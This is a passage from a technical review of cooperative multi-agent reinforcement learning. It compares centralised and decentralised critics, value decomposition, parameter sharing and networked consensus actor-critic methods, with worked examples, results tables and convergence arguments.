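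The number of agents somewhat overstates the difficulty. All agents share one neural network, so a larger team also supplies more training data per step. With 50 or more servers, each agent chooses among 25 to 75 groups of servers, and a fixed Best-Fit rule picks the server within the group. Every agent also observes the state of the whole data centre, either in full or as summaries of each group, which is far more than it would receive on a sparse communication graph.

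### Does the reference point the right way?

Yang and Liu prove that the guidance leaves the stationary points of the original problem unchanged, assuming sufficiently flexible policies and what they call alignment, which means that moving towards the reference from any state increases the expected return. Alignment is a stronger assumption than it looks, because by their own argument a stationary point can exist only if the system sits exactly on the reference in every state it visits. They also say that the reference need not be reachable, since jobs come in whole units and the model's loads are continuous. If it isn't reachable, their assumptions imply that the original problem has no stationary points, so the theorem is vacuous.

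For job scheduling, Yang and Liu verify alignment only for a measure of load imbalance, which they use as a substitute objective. They assume that whatever reduces imbalance also improves the true return. But the reward they train on doesn't include load balance, and its energy term, the sum of each server's load divided by its efficiency, favours filling the most efficient servers first.

Suppose an old server and a new one each have a capacity of 10, with efficiencies of 0.70 and 1.08, the lowest and highest in the simulation. They carry a total load of 12, with no queues. Putting 4 on the old server and 8 on the new one gives an energy term of 4/0.70 + 8/1.08 = 13.1. The reference puts 6 on each, which gives 14.1. Moving towards the reference therefore lowers the immediate reward, and jobs on the old server also take longer to finish. Alignment can then hold only if better balance prevents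 enough queueing later to make up for this, which Yang and Liu don't show.

Yang and Liu's results suggest that the mismatch exists but is mild. Best-Fit, which packs servers tightly and so works against balance, beat DG-PG at every scale up to 100 agents. At N = 50, the runs with the least guidance (α = 0.2) learned more slowly at first but ended slightly better than those with the most (α = 0.8), at −8.75 against −9.04. For teams of up to 50 agents, Yang and Liu therefore start with α at 0.9 and lower it to 0.2 during training. With 100 or more agents they keep it at 0.9, so the largest teams, whose own reward signal is the noisiest, depend most on the model being right.

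Power dispatch is a safer case because the reference is the cheapest way to meet current demand, and both penalties in the reward are zero when the generators reach it. The model nearly provides the solution, and the learned policy has to reach it within the limits on how fast each generator can change its output. The natural baseline would be a controller that simply steers every generator towards that reference, but Yang and Liu did not include one.

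## What does a centralised critic gain, and what does it cost as agents are added?

MAPPO and IPPO differ only in their critics' inputs. MAPPO's critic receives every agent's data, yet the two methods scored about equally in Yang and Liu's data-centre test, with both five and ten agents. Much of the explanation is how the actors use the critic's output.

### Critics that see the whole team

MAPPO trains a team in rounds:

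1. The agents act for a batch of steps, and a central learner records every observation, action and reward.
2. The learner fits a critic V(s) to the returns, where s is the global state or all the observations joined together.
3. For each step it computes an advantage, in the simplest case the temporal-difference error.
4. Each actor uses the advantages to update its policy. The update rule, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

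IPPO follows the same steps, except that agent i's critic takes only that agent's observations as input. Both methods became standard baselines in the early 2020s, after doing unexpectedly well on StarCraft tasks compared with more elaborate methods.

MADDPG gives each agent its own joint critic and suits continuous actions, such as how many seconds of green a traffic signal gives. Agent i's policy outputs one action, aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ), and the agent adds random noise to explore. The learner stores past steps in a replay buffer and draws random samples from it. For each sample, it moves critic i towards the target

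y = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, μ₁(o₁′), …, μ_N(o_N′))

using slowly updated copies of the networks to keep the target steady. It then adjusts the actor along

∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∂Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ

If one more second of green at signal B would raise the critic's estimate, B's policy shifts towards longer greens.

### Joint values built from individual ones

VDN (value decomposition networks) and QMIX have no separate actors. Each agent has a function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) and takes the action with the highest value. During training, a central learner combines these functions into one joint value and moves it towards the team reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. VDN adds them up:

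Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

The best joint action is then easy to find, because each agent can maximise its own term. With ten agents and five actions each, that takes 50 evaluations, whereas searching all the joint actions would take about 9.8 million.

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network whose weights depend on the global state. To keep the maximisation easy, it requires

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

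This is the *monotonicity condition*: raising one agent's value can never lower the joint value. It rules out any task in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what a teammate does. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small breakfast game that happens to have this property:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2: vodka | Agent 2: milk |
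|---|---|---|
| Pickles | 1 | 0 |
| Cereal | 0 | 3 |

No monotonic mix can represent this table. If Q₁ ranks cereal at least as high as pickles, monotonicity requires cereal to be at least as good as pickles with vodka, but the table gives cereal 0 and pickles 1. If Q₁ ranks pickles higher, pickles must be at least as good as cereal with milk, but the table gives cereal the higher value. The closest monotonic fit gives cereal with milk its correct value of 3 and every other pair 1/3, so the agents still choose the best pair.

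They are less lucky in the Climb Game, an older test of coordination:

| Agent 2 | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 1: action 2 | Agent 1: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose VDN fits its sum of individual values to data from uniformly random play. The least-squares fit gives the best pair of actions, (1, 1), a value of −9.2 instead of the true 11, because each action in the pair does badly on average. It gives (3, 3) a value of 8.8 instead of 5, so the agents choose that pair. QMIX can't represent this table either. QTRAN, a later method, relaxes the monotonicity condition by learning an unrestricted joint value alongside the individual ones.

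### Independent learners and non-stationarity

Independent Q-learning gives each agent its own Qᵢ and trains it on that agent's data alone. From agent i's point of view, the probability of moving from state s to s′ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions. The true dynamics T stay fixed, but Tᵢ changes whenever a teammate changes its policy. This is *non-stationarity*. In the breakfast game, cereal is worth 1.5 to agent 1 while agent 2 picks milk half the time, and 2.7 once agent 2 picks it 90% of the time. A replay buffer makes matters worse for independent Q-learning because it holds samples from teammates' old policies. IPPO avoids most of this by discarding its data after each round.

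A joint critic avoids this problem fully in one-step games but only partly in longer tasks, because the value of a joint action also depends on what the team does afterwards. As Lyu and colleagues note, both kinds of critic estimate returns under the current policies, so both go out of date when the policies change.

### Why the average gradient is the same

Lyu and colleagues proved that, once both critics have converged, a centralised critic and a local one give each actor the same gradient on average. The centralised critic gives a value Q(h, a) for everyone's histories and actions, while the local critic gives Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ). The argument has three steps:

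1. A converged local critic is the average of the centralised one over everything agent i can't see: Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ].
2. Agent i's score, ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ), depends only on its own history and action, so it stays constant while we take that average.
3. Therefore E[Q(h, a) × score] = E[Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) × score].

With a centralised critic, the averaging over teammates happens in the actor's updates instead of in the critic. This shift causes the extra noise in Kuba and colleagues' theorem.

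In the Climb Game, a centralised critic quickly learns that the joint action (1, 1) is worth 11. But if agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's action 1 earns 11, −30 and 0 equally often, so its average value is −6.3, compared with 3.7 for action 3. Centralised and decentralised critics both push agent 1 towards action 3, a problem the literature calls *action shadowing*. If agent 2 splits its remaining probability evenly between its other two actions, action 1 becomes agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 already plays action 1 more than about 65% of the time.

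In 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on (3, 3), for a reward of 5, even though agent 2 could have raised the reward to 6 by switching to action 2. A single controller that chose both actions found the joint action with a reward of 11. Knowing the best joint action doesn't help if the actors only receive its value averaged over what their teammates currently do.

### Where the argument stops

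The theorem assumes converged critics, on-policy data and actors that use the critic's value in the standard policy gradient. It doesn't cover VDN or QMIX, whose agents act directly on their learned values.

The most important assumption is that the critic has converged, since a critic in training always lags behind the policies. This lag makes a local critic harder to train, because its averages become outdated whenever a teammate's policy changes. With a moderate number of agents, Lyu and colleagues expect the centralised critic to learn more stably and with less bias. The advantage can disappear in larger teams, where a centralised critic has to generalise from the small share of joint actions the agents have tried.

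In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, mostly with 20 runs per method, centralised and local critics performed similarly on most tasks, including StarCraft. Where they differed, the local critic usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. They can listen for noisy clues before opening a door, and earn 20 if both open the right one but lose 100 if they open different ones. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and always opened a prearranged door. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the centralised critic's noisier updates, which made it hard for the two policies to stay coordinated for several steps. In another task, where agents must catch a target at the same moment, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12.

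A critic that sees only the state can break the equality even after it has converged. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that its gradient can have an unbounded bias when agents see only part of the state. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the state includes where the tiger is but not what the agents have heard, so listening doesn't change it. A state-only critic therefore gives the team the same value whether or not it has heard anything, and listening appears to bring a penalty and no benefit.

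The bias enters when the critic's estimate of the next state's value replaces the rest of the return. If the actor uses the full observed return and subtracts V(s) only as a baseline, the gradient remains correct on average. Giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories also avoids the bias. Lyu and colleagues recommend this even though it makes the gradient noisier in theory. They also found no significant differences between critics on most popular benchmarks, partly because the agents can observe so much in those benchmarks that the bias hardly matters.

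### The bill for a larger team

Suppose each agent observes 20 numbers and has five actions, which the critic receives as five inputs. A local critic has 25 inputs for any team size. A joint critic has 25N. If its first layer has 256 units and each number takes four bytes to send, the costs are:

| Agents (N) | Inputs to a joint critic | First-layer weights, one critic | First-layer weights, one critic per agent | Data sent to the centre per step |
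|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 64,000 | 640,000 | 840 bytes |
| 100 | 2,500 | 640,000 | 64 million | 8.4 kB |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 6.4 million | 6.4 billion | 84 kB |

The last column counts 20 observations and one action number per agent. A simulator only has to copy this data in memory, but real machines have to send it all to one place, and the centre has to send updated policies back. The amounts here are small, but would be far larger with camera images. If each agent also observes every other agent, the number of inputs grows with N² instead of N.

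The fixed input size also makes it awkward to change the number of agents. A critic built for ten agents has no inputs for an eleventh, and QMIX's mixing network has the same problem. Designers can reserve spare inputs, or use attention or averaging, which accept any number of agents. The trained actors don't need the critic, but a policy that works in a team of ten may not suit a team of twenty.

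In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents that share one set of weights and one team reward. They trained teams of four, then ran the same model in teams of up to sixteen without retraining. In one task, each agent holds a private number and at least one agent must report the full sorted list. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Their method clearly outperformed the comparison methods in teams of up to twelve, but every method struggled at sixteen. The task itself gets harder as the team grows. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded with probability 0.98, a given agent collects all the numbers 94% of the time in a team of four and 74% in a team of sixteen. In a search task that any agent could finish alone, larger teams did better. Each condition had only one training run, so the team size at which performance collapses could easily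 differ in another run.

Learning also stops if the centre fails, although under CTDE the agents can keep acting on their latest policies.

### What parameter sharing saves

A hundred agents with separate networks of 10,000 weights each need a million weights in total. If they share one network, they need only 10,000, and every step gives that network a hundred training samples instead of one. The samples are not independent, since they come from the same moment, but the saving is still large. A new agent can also start with a copy of the trained policy.

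Sharing a policy hurts performance when agents need different roles and the network has no input that distinguishes them. Suppose two agents with the same observation must go to different landmarks. If each independently goes left with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. With separate policies, they could split up every time.

Parameter sharing also makes centralised and decentralised training harder to distinguish. IPPO with a shared network has local critics, but its updates use data from all agents, so it is a form of centralised training. "Independent" and "centralised" methods in a comparison may therefore differ only in the critic's input.

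### Comparisons of trained teams

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared nine methods on a simulated task-allocation problem. Agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. The table gives average returns over five training runs for some settings. MAA2C is a simpler relative of MAPPO and also has a centralised critic.

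| Agents | Tasks | Grid | MAA2C | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 10×6 | 513 | 513 | 513 | 502 | 496 |
| 5 | 12 | 10×6 | 507 | 507 | 507 | 500 | 488 |
| 5 | 25 | 50×30 | 872 | 846 | 846 | 856 | 854 |
| 9 | 25 | 50×30 | 929 | 908 | 908 | 900 | 872 |
| 5 | 100 | 50×30 | 6,090 | 5,974 | 5,974 | 5,934 | 6,106 |

MAPPO and IPPO have identical reported returns in seven of the nine settings. Every agent sees the full state in this problem, so IPPO's "local" critic can receive the same information as MAPPO's, which probably explains the match. These results don't show whether a centralised critic helps.

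The two Q-learning columns are more informative. On the large grid with 25 tasks, QMIX and independent Q-learning were level with five agents, but QMIX led by 28 points with nine. With nine agents, an average of 0.62 agents lost a turn at each decision under independent Q-learning, compared with 0.37 under QMIX. Joint training seems to help most when many agents compete for few tasks. With five agents and 100 tasks, no method had a significant lead.

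Central control reached its limit much sooner, and Cardei and colleagues could run it only with three agents. The network has one output per joint action, so with twelve tasks it needs 15³ = 3,375 outputs for three agents and 15⁵ = 759,375 for five.

They also ran tests on two established benchmarks. In one, agents forage for food that may take several of them to lift. In the other, agents deliver shelves in a warehouse, and each sees only part of the floor.

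| Task | Agents | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, full view | 2 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.23 |
| Foraging, full view | 3 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Foraging, partial view | 2 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Foraging, partial view | 3 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |
| Warehouse, tiny | 2 | 3.4 ± 5.1 | 2.7 ± 1.7 |
| Warehouse, tiny | 4 | 4.7 ± 6.2 | 18.5 ± 12.7 |
| Warehouse, small | 4 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 1.9 |

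The centralised critic may have helped three foragers with a partial view, but it did worse with four warehouse robots. Neither result is firm, because the intervals are wide and Cardei and colleagues did not tune MAPPO or IPPO for each environment. QMIX did worse than independent Q-learning in all four foraging settings (0.24 against 0.63 with three agents and a partial view), so pooled information did not make up for whatever else went wrong in its training.

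Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting positions in which trained teams fail. Their "centralised" teams share one Q-network, while their "decentralised" teams use independent Q-learning. In Simple Spread, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, the average returns from random starting positions were:

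| Agents | Shared network | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −56.6 | −34.5 |
| 3 | −127.9 | −103.7 |
| 4 | −214.3 | −184.9 |
| 5 | −313.8 | −282.3 |
| 6 | −415.0 | −396.4 |

In Simple Spread, independent training did better than the shared network at every team size, though its lead shrank from 39% of the shared network's score with two agents to 4% with six. In a task where one agent speaks and the other moves, the shared network did better, scoring −34.8 against −48.1 for independent training. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about roles, since sharing should help the interchangeable agents of Simple Spread and hinder a speaker and a listener.

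The training setups probably matter more here than the regimes. Gross and colleagues trained the shared networks for 100 million steps and the independent ones for 100,000, and used different software for each. In a separate series with two agents, the shared network scored −76 after 10,000 steps, −193 after ten million and −57 after 100 million. The tables can't show which regime is better when training is this erratic.

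Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, used tables instead of neural networks. Two predators chase two prey on a small grid, with different limits on speed and stamina. Independent learners each keep a table over their own five actions, while a centralised pair shares one table over its 25 joint actions. Each member of that pair normally acts by averaging the joint table over its partner's possible actions. After 200,000 training episodes, centralised learning did worse for both predators and prey. The difference was significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the 5×5 grid and in all 24 on the 8×8 grid.

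In another version, both predators took the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time to two captures by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid it never helped, and it made the predators 6 to 15% slower, probably because they had too little experience there. In 80 to 94% of visits on the larger grid, they had never tried the joint action rated best in their table, compared with 14 to 27% on the small one. As in the Climb Game, the joint table was useful when the agents could act on it together, but only after they had tried enough of its joint actions. Four predators would have 625 joint actions to try in each state, instead of the 25 that two predators have.

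The same lack of experience can also distort a comparison. When both teams used the same method on the 8×8 grid at equal speed, captures took 5.5 more steps with centralised learning than with independent learning. But the independent learners broke ties between equally rated actions by taking the first on the list, while the centralised learners chose at random. When Atif and Atif made the independent learners choose at random too, captures took 5.6 fewer steps with centralised learning than with independent learning.

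## How do agents that talk only to their neighbours learn a shared goal?

A traffic signal that receives only its own reward can't measure whether the road as a whole is doing better. Zhang and colleagues proposed an algorithm in which each signal keeps its own estimate of the team's value, updates it using its own reward, and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. They also gave the first convergence proof for networked agents that use function approximation, and many later networked methods build on their algorithm.

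### Why each agent can compute its own part of the gradient

The joint policy is the product of the local policies, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent. Agent i's parameters θᵢ appear only in agent i's term, which gives

∇_{θᵢ} J = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ|s) × Q(s, a)]

The first factor is agent i's own score, which it can compute without knowing anyone else's policy. The second is the value of the joint action to the team, which is the same number for every agent. (There is no discounting here. Q is the total amount by which the team's average reward is expected to exceed its long-run level J from now on.)

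The agents therefore have to agree on Q, which no agent can learn alone because it depends on everyone's rewards. They don't have to agree on a policy, and averaging their policies would often be harmful, since A and C may need to act differently in the same state.

In each iteration, agent i does the following, where ωᵢ are the parameters of its critic, β is the critic's step size and α is the actor's:

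1. It observes its reward rᵢ and the new state s′, chooses its next action, and observes the next joint action a′.
2. It computes its local temporal-difference error, δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ). Here μᵢ is a running average of its own rewards, which it then updates.
3. It updates its critic to ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + βδᵢ∇Q.
4. It computes its local advantage, which is Q(s, a; ωᵢ) minus the average of Q over its own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed.
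5. It updates its policy, θᵢ ← θᵢ + α × advantage × score.
6. It sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and takes the consensus step, ωᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼω̃ⱼ.

The term subtracted in step 4 is COMA's baseline. Steps 4 and 5 use the critic from before the current update, so new information reaches the policy one iteration later.

### One round with three signals

Suppose signal A releases a column of cars while B holds traffic at red, so A's queue empties and B's fills up. To keep the arithmetic short, the critic has a single parameter ω, with Q = ω when A releases and B holds, and Q = 0 otherwise. All three copies of ω start at 0, β is 0.1, and the weights are the Metropolis weights for the line A–B–C. Both Q terms in the error are zero, because ω starts at 0 and the next joint action is a different one.

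| Signal | Reward | Running average | Local error | ω before messages | ω after consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | −13 | −4 | −9 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

A did well by its own reward, but the team's average reward was −5, worse than its usual −3. A single exchange of messages turns A's estimate negative. The copies still differ, but their average is −0.2, the same value a central critic would have computed from the team's error of −2.

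Suppose the same situation comes up again before the copies of ω change, and each signal picks either action with probability 1/2. If A releases while B holds, A's local advantage is −0.1 − (−0.05) = −0.05, so A becomes less likely to release. Without the messages, A's advantage would have been +0.15, and A would have learned to flood B. B's advantage is −0.1. C's is zero, even though its copy of ω is furthest from 0, because C's action doesn't change this critic's estimate.

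The method gives only limited privacy, although Zhang and colleagues say it preserves privacy because agents never send their rewards or policies. B receives messages from both of its neighbours and knows the weights, so it can work out A's copy of ω at the start of each round. If that copy then changes by 0.3 with a step size of 0.1, B can infer that A's error was +3. From a series of such messages, B can reconstruct A's rewards up to a constant. Every agent also sees the others' actions, so it can estimate their policies.

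### Learning the team's reward function

The first algorithm needs the next joint action before it can update its critic. A second algorithm by Zhang and colleagues needs only the current state, the current joint action and the next state. Its critic V(s; v) estimates the value of each state, and its actor uses a temporal-difference error in place of the local advantage.

The local error won't do for this purpose, because A's would be +3 in the round above. Each agent therefore also learns a model R̄(s, a; λ) of the team's average reward. It fits the model to its own rewards and averages the parameters λ with its neighbours'. It averages v and μ in the same way, and its actor uses

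δ̃ᵢ = R̄(s, a; λᵢ) − μᵢ + V(s′; vᵢ) − V(s; vᵢ)

With accurate estimates, all three signals would get −5 − (−3) = −2, plus the change in V, even though C did nothing to cause the jam. The second algorithm thus brings back the noise from other agents' actions that the local advantage removes, but its critic only has to estimate the values of states instead of every combination of state and joint action.

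### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem for the first algorithm has two parts, both of which hold with probability one. If the policies stay fixed, every agent's critic converges to the same parameters, the ones that a central temporal-difference learner with access to all the rewards would reach. If the policies change slowly, they converge to stable points at which the estimated gradient is zero, apart from possible stops at the edge of the permitted parameter range. A parallel theorem covers the second algorithm. The main assumptions are:

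- **A linear critic.** Q is a weighted sum of fixed features, Q(s, a; ω) = ωᵀφ(s, a). The features must be linearly independent and unable to add up to a constant, since adding a constant to Q leaves the error unchanged and the solution would not be unique.
- **Two time scales.** Both step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The ratio α/β also goes to zero, so the critic sees an almost fixed policy.
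- **Suitable weights.** The matrix W may be random and change at every step, so its columns need to sum to one only on average. Non-zero weights stay above some positive minimum. The expected disagreement must shrink with each averaging step, and W must not depend on the new rewards, given the past.
- **Regular behaviour.** Rewards are bounded, every action keeps a positive probability, and the team keeps returning to every state. The policy parameters stay in a bounded set.

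An agent can make its row of W sum to one on its own, but whether its column also sums to one depends on the weights other agents give its messages. With one-way links, the column may not sum to one.

The proof treats the average of the critics separately from their disagreement. All agents use linear critics with the same features φ(s, a), so the average of their errors equals the error of a single critic with the average parameters and the average reward. When the columns of the weight matrix sum to one, the average critic therefore changes exactly as a central critic would, however much the agents' critics differ.

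Each consensus step shrinks the disagreement by a constant factor, while new rewards add an amount proportional to the step size β. On the three-signal line, the factor is 2/3. If A's updates keep pulling e above the average and C's keep pulling e below it, A's copy settles 2βe above the average. This gap disappears only because β goes to zero, so a constant step size would leave some disagreement.

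The time scales separate slowly in practice. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used step sizes of β = 1/t^0.65 for the critic and α = 1/t^0.85 for the actor. The actor's step size is still a quarter of the critic's after a thousand steps, and about a sixteenth after a million.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't guarantee the best policy. A linear critic usually can't represent Q exactly, which biases the gradient, and the policies end up near a local optimum only if this error is small. Even a perfect critic would not prevent the action shadowing seen in the Climb Game. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) identifies multiple agents and partial observability as separate obstacles to global convergence. When policies can't depend on the full state, all the local gradients can be zero even though one agent could still do better by changing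 only its own policy.

### How the experiments compare

Zhang and colleagues first tested both algorithms with 20 agents, each with two actions, in an environment with 20 states. The agents communicated over a random graph that had about 38 of the 190 possible links and changed at every step. Both algorithms reached the same return as their centralised versions and learned similar policies. The agents' critics matched each other long before learning finished, though they converged more slowly than a central critic.

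The matching returns are weak evidence, because learning hardly raises returns in this environment. Each agent's average reward for each state and joint action was an independent random number between 0 and 4. Averaged over 20 agents, these rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. A team that acts partly at random also averages over a huge number of joint actions, so a typical team earns within 0.01 of 2 even if every agent picks its favourite action 80% of the time.

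In the second, more demanding test, ten agents with small neural networks each had to reach their own assigned landmark without colliding. Over ten runs, the networked agents came close to the centralised returns but learned slightly more slowly. The second algorithm seemed to do better and vary less than the first, despite its noisier actor, probably because its state-value critic doesn't have to distinguish between the team's nearly ten million joint actions.

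Neither test included agents that learned without messages. In the landmark task, agents affect one another mainly through collisions, so independent learners might also have done well. The experiments show that networked agents can perform about as well as centrally trained ones, but not that the consensus step makes this possible.

### Only the rewards are local

The method depends on every agent seeing the full state and everyone's actions, because averaging works only when all agents multiply their errors by the same φ(s, a). In the landmark task, each agent needed a 40-number state and ten actions at every step, and only the other nine agents' rewards were hidden from it. A radio network that could deliver the state and actions could easily carry the rewards too, and each agent could then run a central critic by itself.

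The method makes most sense when every agent can observe the state and everyone's actions through shared sensors, but rewards are private. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the reward is shared as well, agents need no messages to estimate the team's value.

Some extensions need even more information. *Decentralized Deterministic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grosnit, Cai and Wynter, 2021) adapts the method to continuous actions and deterministic policies, with a similar convergence proof. In its off-policy version, the agents explore with one policy while they improve another, so each agent has to know both what the others did and what they would have done under the policies they are improving.

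### Averaging policies instead of critics

Zhang and Zavlanos (2019), in *Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus*, reversed the roles of the critic and the policy. Each agent keeps its critic private and uses it to estimate only its own return. It also holds a copy of the joint policy, with parameters for every agent on the team, and averages this copy with its neighbours' copies.

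Averaging works because the team's return is the sum of the agents' returns, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. A changes its copy of the settings for A, B and C to reduce A's queue, while B changes its copy of the same settings to reduce B's. Averaging combines these changes into a step that helps the team. A's settings are averaged only with other copies of A's settings, so the signals can still have different roles.

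| | Critic consensus | Policy consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's critic estimates | The team's average return | The agent's own return |
| Each agent's policy parameters cover | Its own actions | Every agent's actions |
| Agents exchange | Critic parameters | Policy parameters |
| Agents keep to themselves | Rewards and policies | Rewards and critics |
| Each agent observes | Full state and joint action | Full state and joint action |

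Policy consensus is difficult in practice because the whole team would have to act on A's copy for a while to measure how good it is, then do the same for B's and C's. Zhang and Zavlanos avoid this by having every agent follow a fixed exploration policy while they improve the copies in the background. This changes the objective, which now weights states by how often the exploration policy visits them. The gradient is also approximate, and the theorem guarantees convergence only to points where this approximate gradient is zero.

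The test had six dispatch centres on a 2×3 grid that sent vehicles to one another to meet changing demand. The copies reached agreement over five runs, and the return generally rose, although one agent's copy got worse. The test did not include a comparison with critic consensus or a central learner.

In a simpler kind of policy consensus, interchangeable agents maintain one common policy by averaging their actors. This works like parameter sharing but without a central coordinator, and it has the same drawback when agents have different roles.

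### Networked MADDPG

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* removes the need to see the full state. MADDPG's critic target needs every agent's next action, which depends on what that agent observes. Here, each agent's actor guesses the whole joint action from its own observation. The agent carries out its own part and uses the rest to fill in the critic's target. These guesses are called *surrogate policies*. The critic trains on the joint actions the team took, so each agent still sees the others' actions.

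Surrogate policies can clash. Two agents may each plan for the other to take the left landmark. To bring the plans closer together, the networked versions link the agents' critics in one of two ways:

- **Hard consensus** is the ordinary consensus step, applied to the critics after every learning step.
- **Soft consensus** leaves the parameters in place and adds a penalty to the critic's loss, proportional to Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ|ωᵢ − ωⱼ|²/|ωⱼ|². The critic can then stay different from its neighbours' if its own data justify it.

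The main test was Simple Spread, with runs of between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Ordinary MADDPG had the best final score with two and three agents. With four and five, all methods reached about the same final score, but MADDPG took longer. With ten, MADDPG and hard consensus were unstable, while soft consensus and the version without messages were stable. The networked versions never beat the one without messages. All the methods learned effective policies only for two and three agents, so the results for larger teams mostly compare ineffective policies.

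Messages could add little in this task, because all agents received the same reward and each observed the relative positions of all landmarks and all other agents. The averaging was also very weak, since each agent by default gave its teammates a combined weight of only 0.001. At that setting, ten fully linked agents using hard consensus need more than 600 averaging steps to halve a disagreement. On a ring where each agent listens to one neighbour, they need about 3,600. The ring gave similar scores in the experiment, but this is little evidence about sparse graphs, because even the fully linked agents were nearly independent.

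Stronger averaging, with the weight on teammates raised to 0.05, made hard consensus unstable with three agents and stopped it from converging in larger teams, while soft consensus remained stable.

### Averaging numbers instead of networks

Part of the trouble is probably that the agents average the parameters of neural networks. Consider a network with two hidden units and the output v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x). With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), it outputs x. With w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), the hidden units swap places and it still outputs x. Averaging the two sets of parameters makes every weight zero, so the output is always 0. Two agents whose critics compute the same values can therefore end up with a useless critic. This is less likely if the agents start from identical networks and average them frequently, but the exact match with a central critic holds only for linear critics.

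Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) conclude in *Networked Agents in the Dark* that averaging critic parameters isn't enough when critics are non-linear or agents see only part of the state. In their method, DNA-MARL, agents average the critic's *targets* instead. After an episode, each agent computes the target yᵢ = rᵢ + γV(oᵢ′; ωᵢ) for every step, averages its targets with its neighbours' over K rounds, and trains its own critic on the result. With many rounds, each critic learns to predict the team's average target from its agent's observation, whereas the agents are independent learners if K = 0.

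An agent doesn't need to see the state or anyone else's actions for this, and the critics can have different designs. The messages can also be much smaller. Each network in the MADDPG experiment had more than 260,000 weights, in five hidden layers of 256 units, whereas a 100-step episode requires only 100 numbers per neighbour in each round. DNA-MARL outperformed earlier networked methods on standard benchmarks.

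If all agents share the same reward, they can average temporal-difference errors instead. VDN trains every agent on the sum of all agents' errors. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) has each agent estimate this sum by taking a single consensus step and multiplying the result by N, the number of agents. For example, if A, B and C are connected in a line and have errors of +3, −9 and 0, the true sum is −6, but their estimates are −3, −6 and −9 respectively.

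All three estimates have the right sign, but A's includes nothing from C. On a line of a hundred signals, each would average over itself and at most two neighbours, then multiply the result by a hundred. Interchangeable agents also align their network parameters through *gradient tracking*, in which they exchange their parameters and their estimates of the team's average gradient. On ten benchmark tasks, both versions came close to centrally trained VDN.

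## How much does a sparse communication graph slow learning?

On a line of a hundred signals, information moves one link per consensus step, so it takes 99 steps to get from one end to the other. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives no time scale for this, but the spectral gap does, and the gap can be found exactly for simple graphs with a short calculation.

### How fast disagreement shrinks

Write the agents' copies of one parameter as x = x̄ + d, where x̄ is their average and d lists how far each copy is from it. If W is symmetric, a consensus step leaves x̄ unchanged and multiplies each pattern in d by its eigenvalue, as on the three-signal line. The patterns are perpendicular, so if their sizes are c₂, …, c_N and their eigenvalues λ₂, …, λ_N, then

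|Wd|² = Σ λₖ²cₖ² ≤ λ² Σ cₖ² = λ²|d|²

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue size. After t steps, at most a fraction λᵗ of the disagreement remains. A hundredfold cut therefore takes at most ln 100 / ln(1/λ) steps, which is about 4.6 divided by the gap when the gap is small. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, give the same bound for a W that isn't symmetric, with the second-largest singular value in place of λ.

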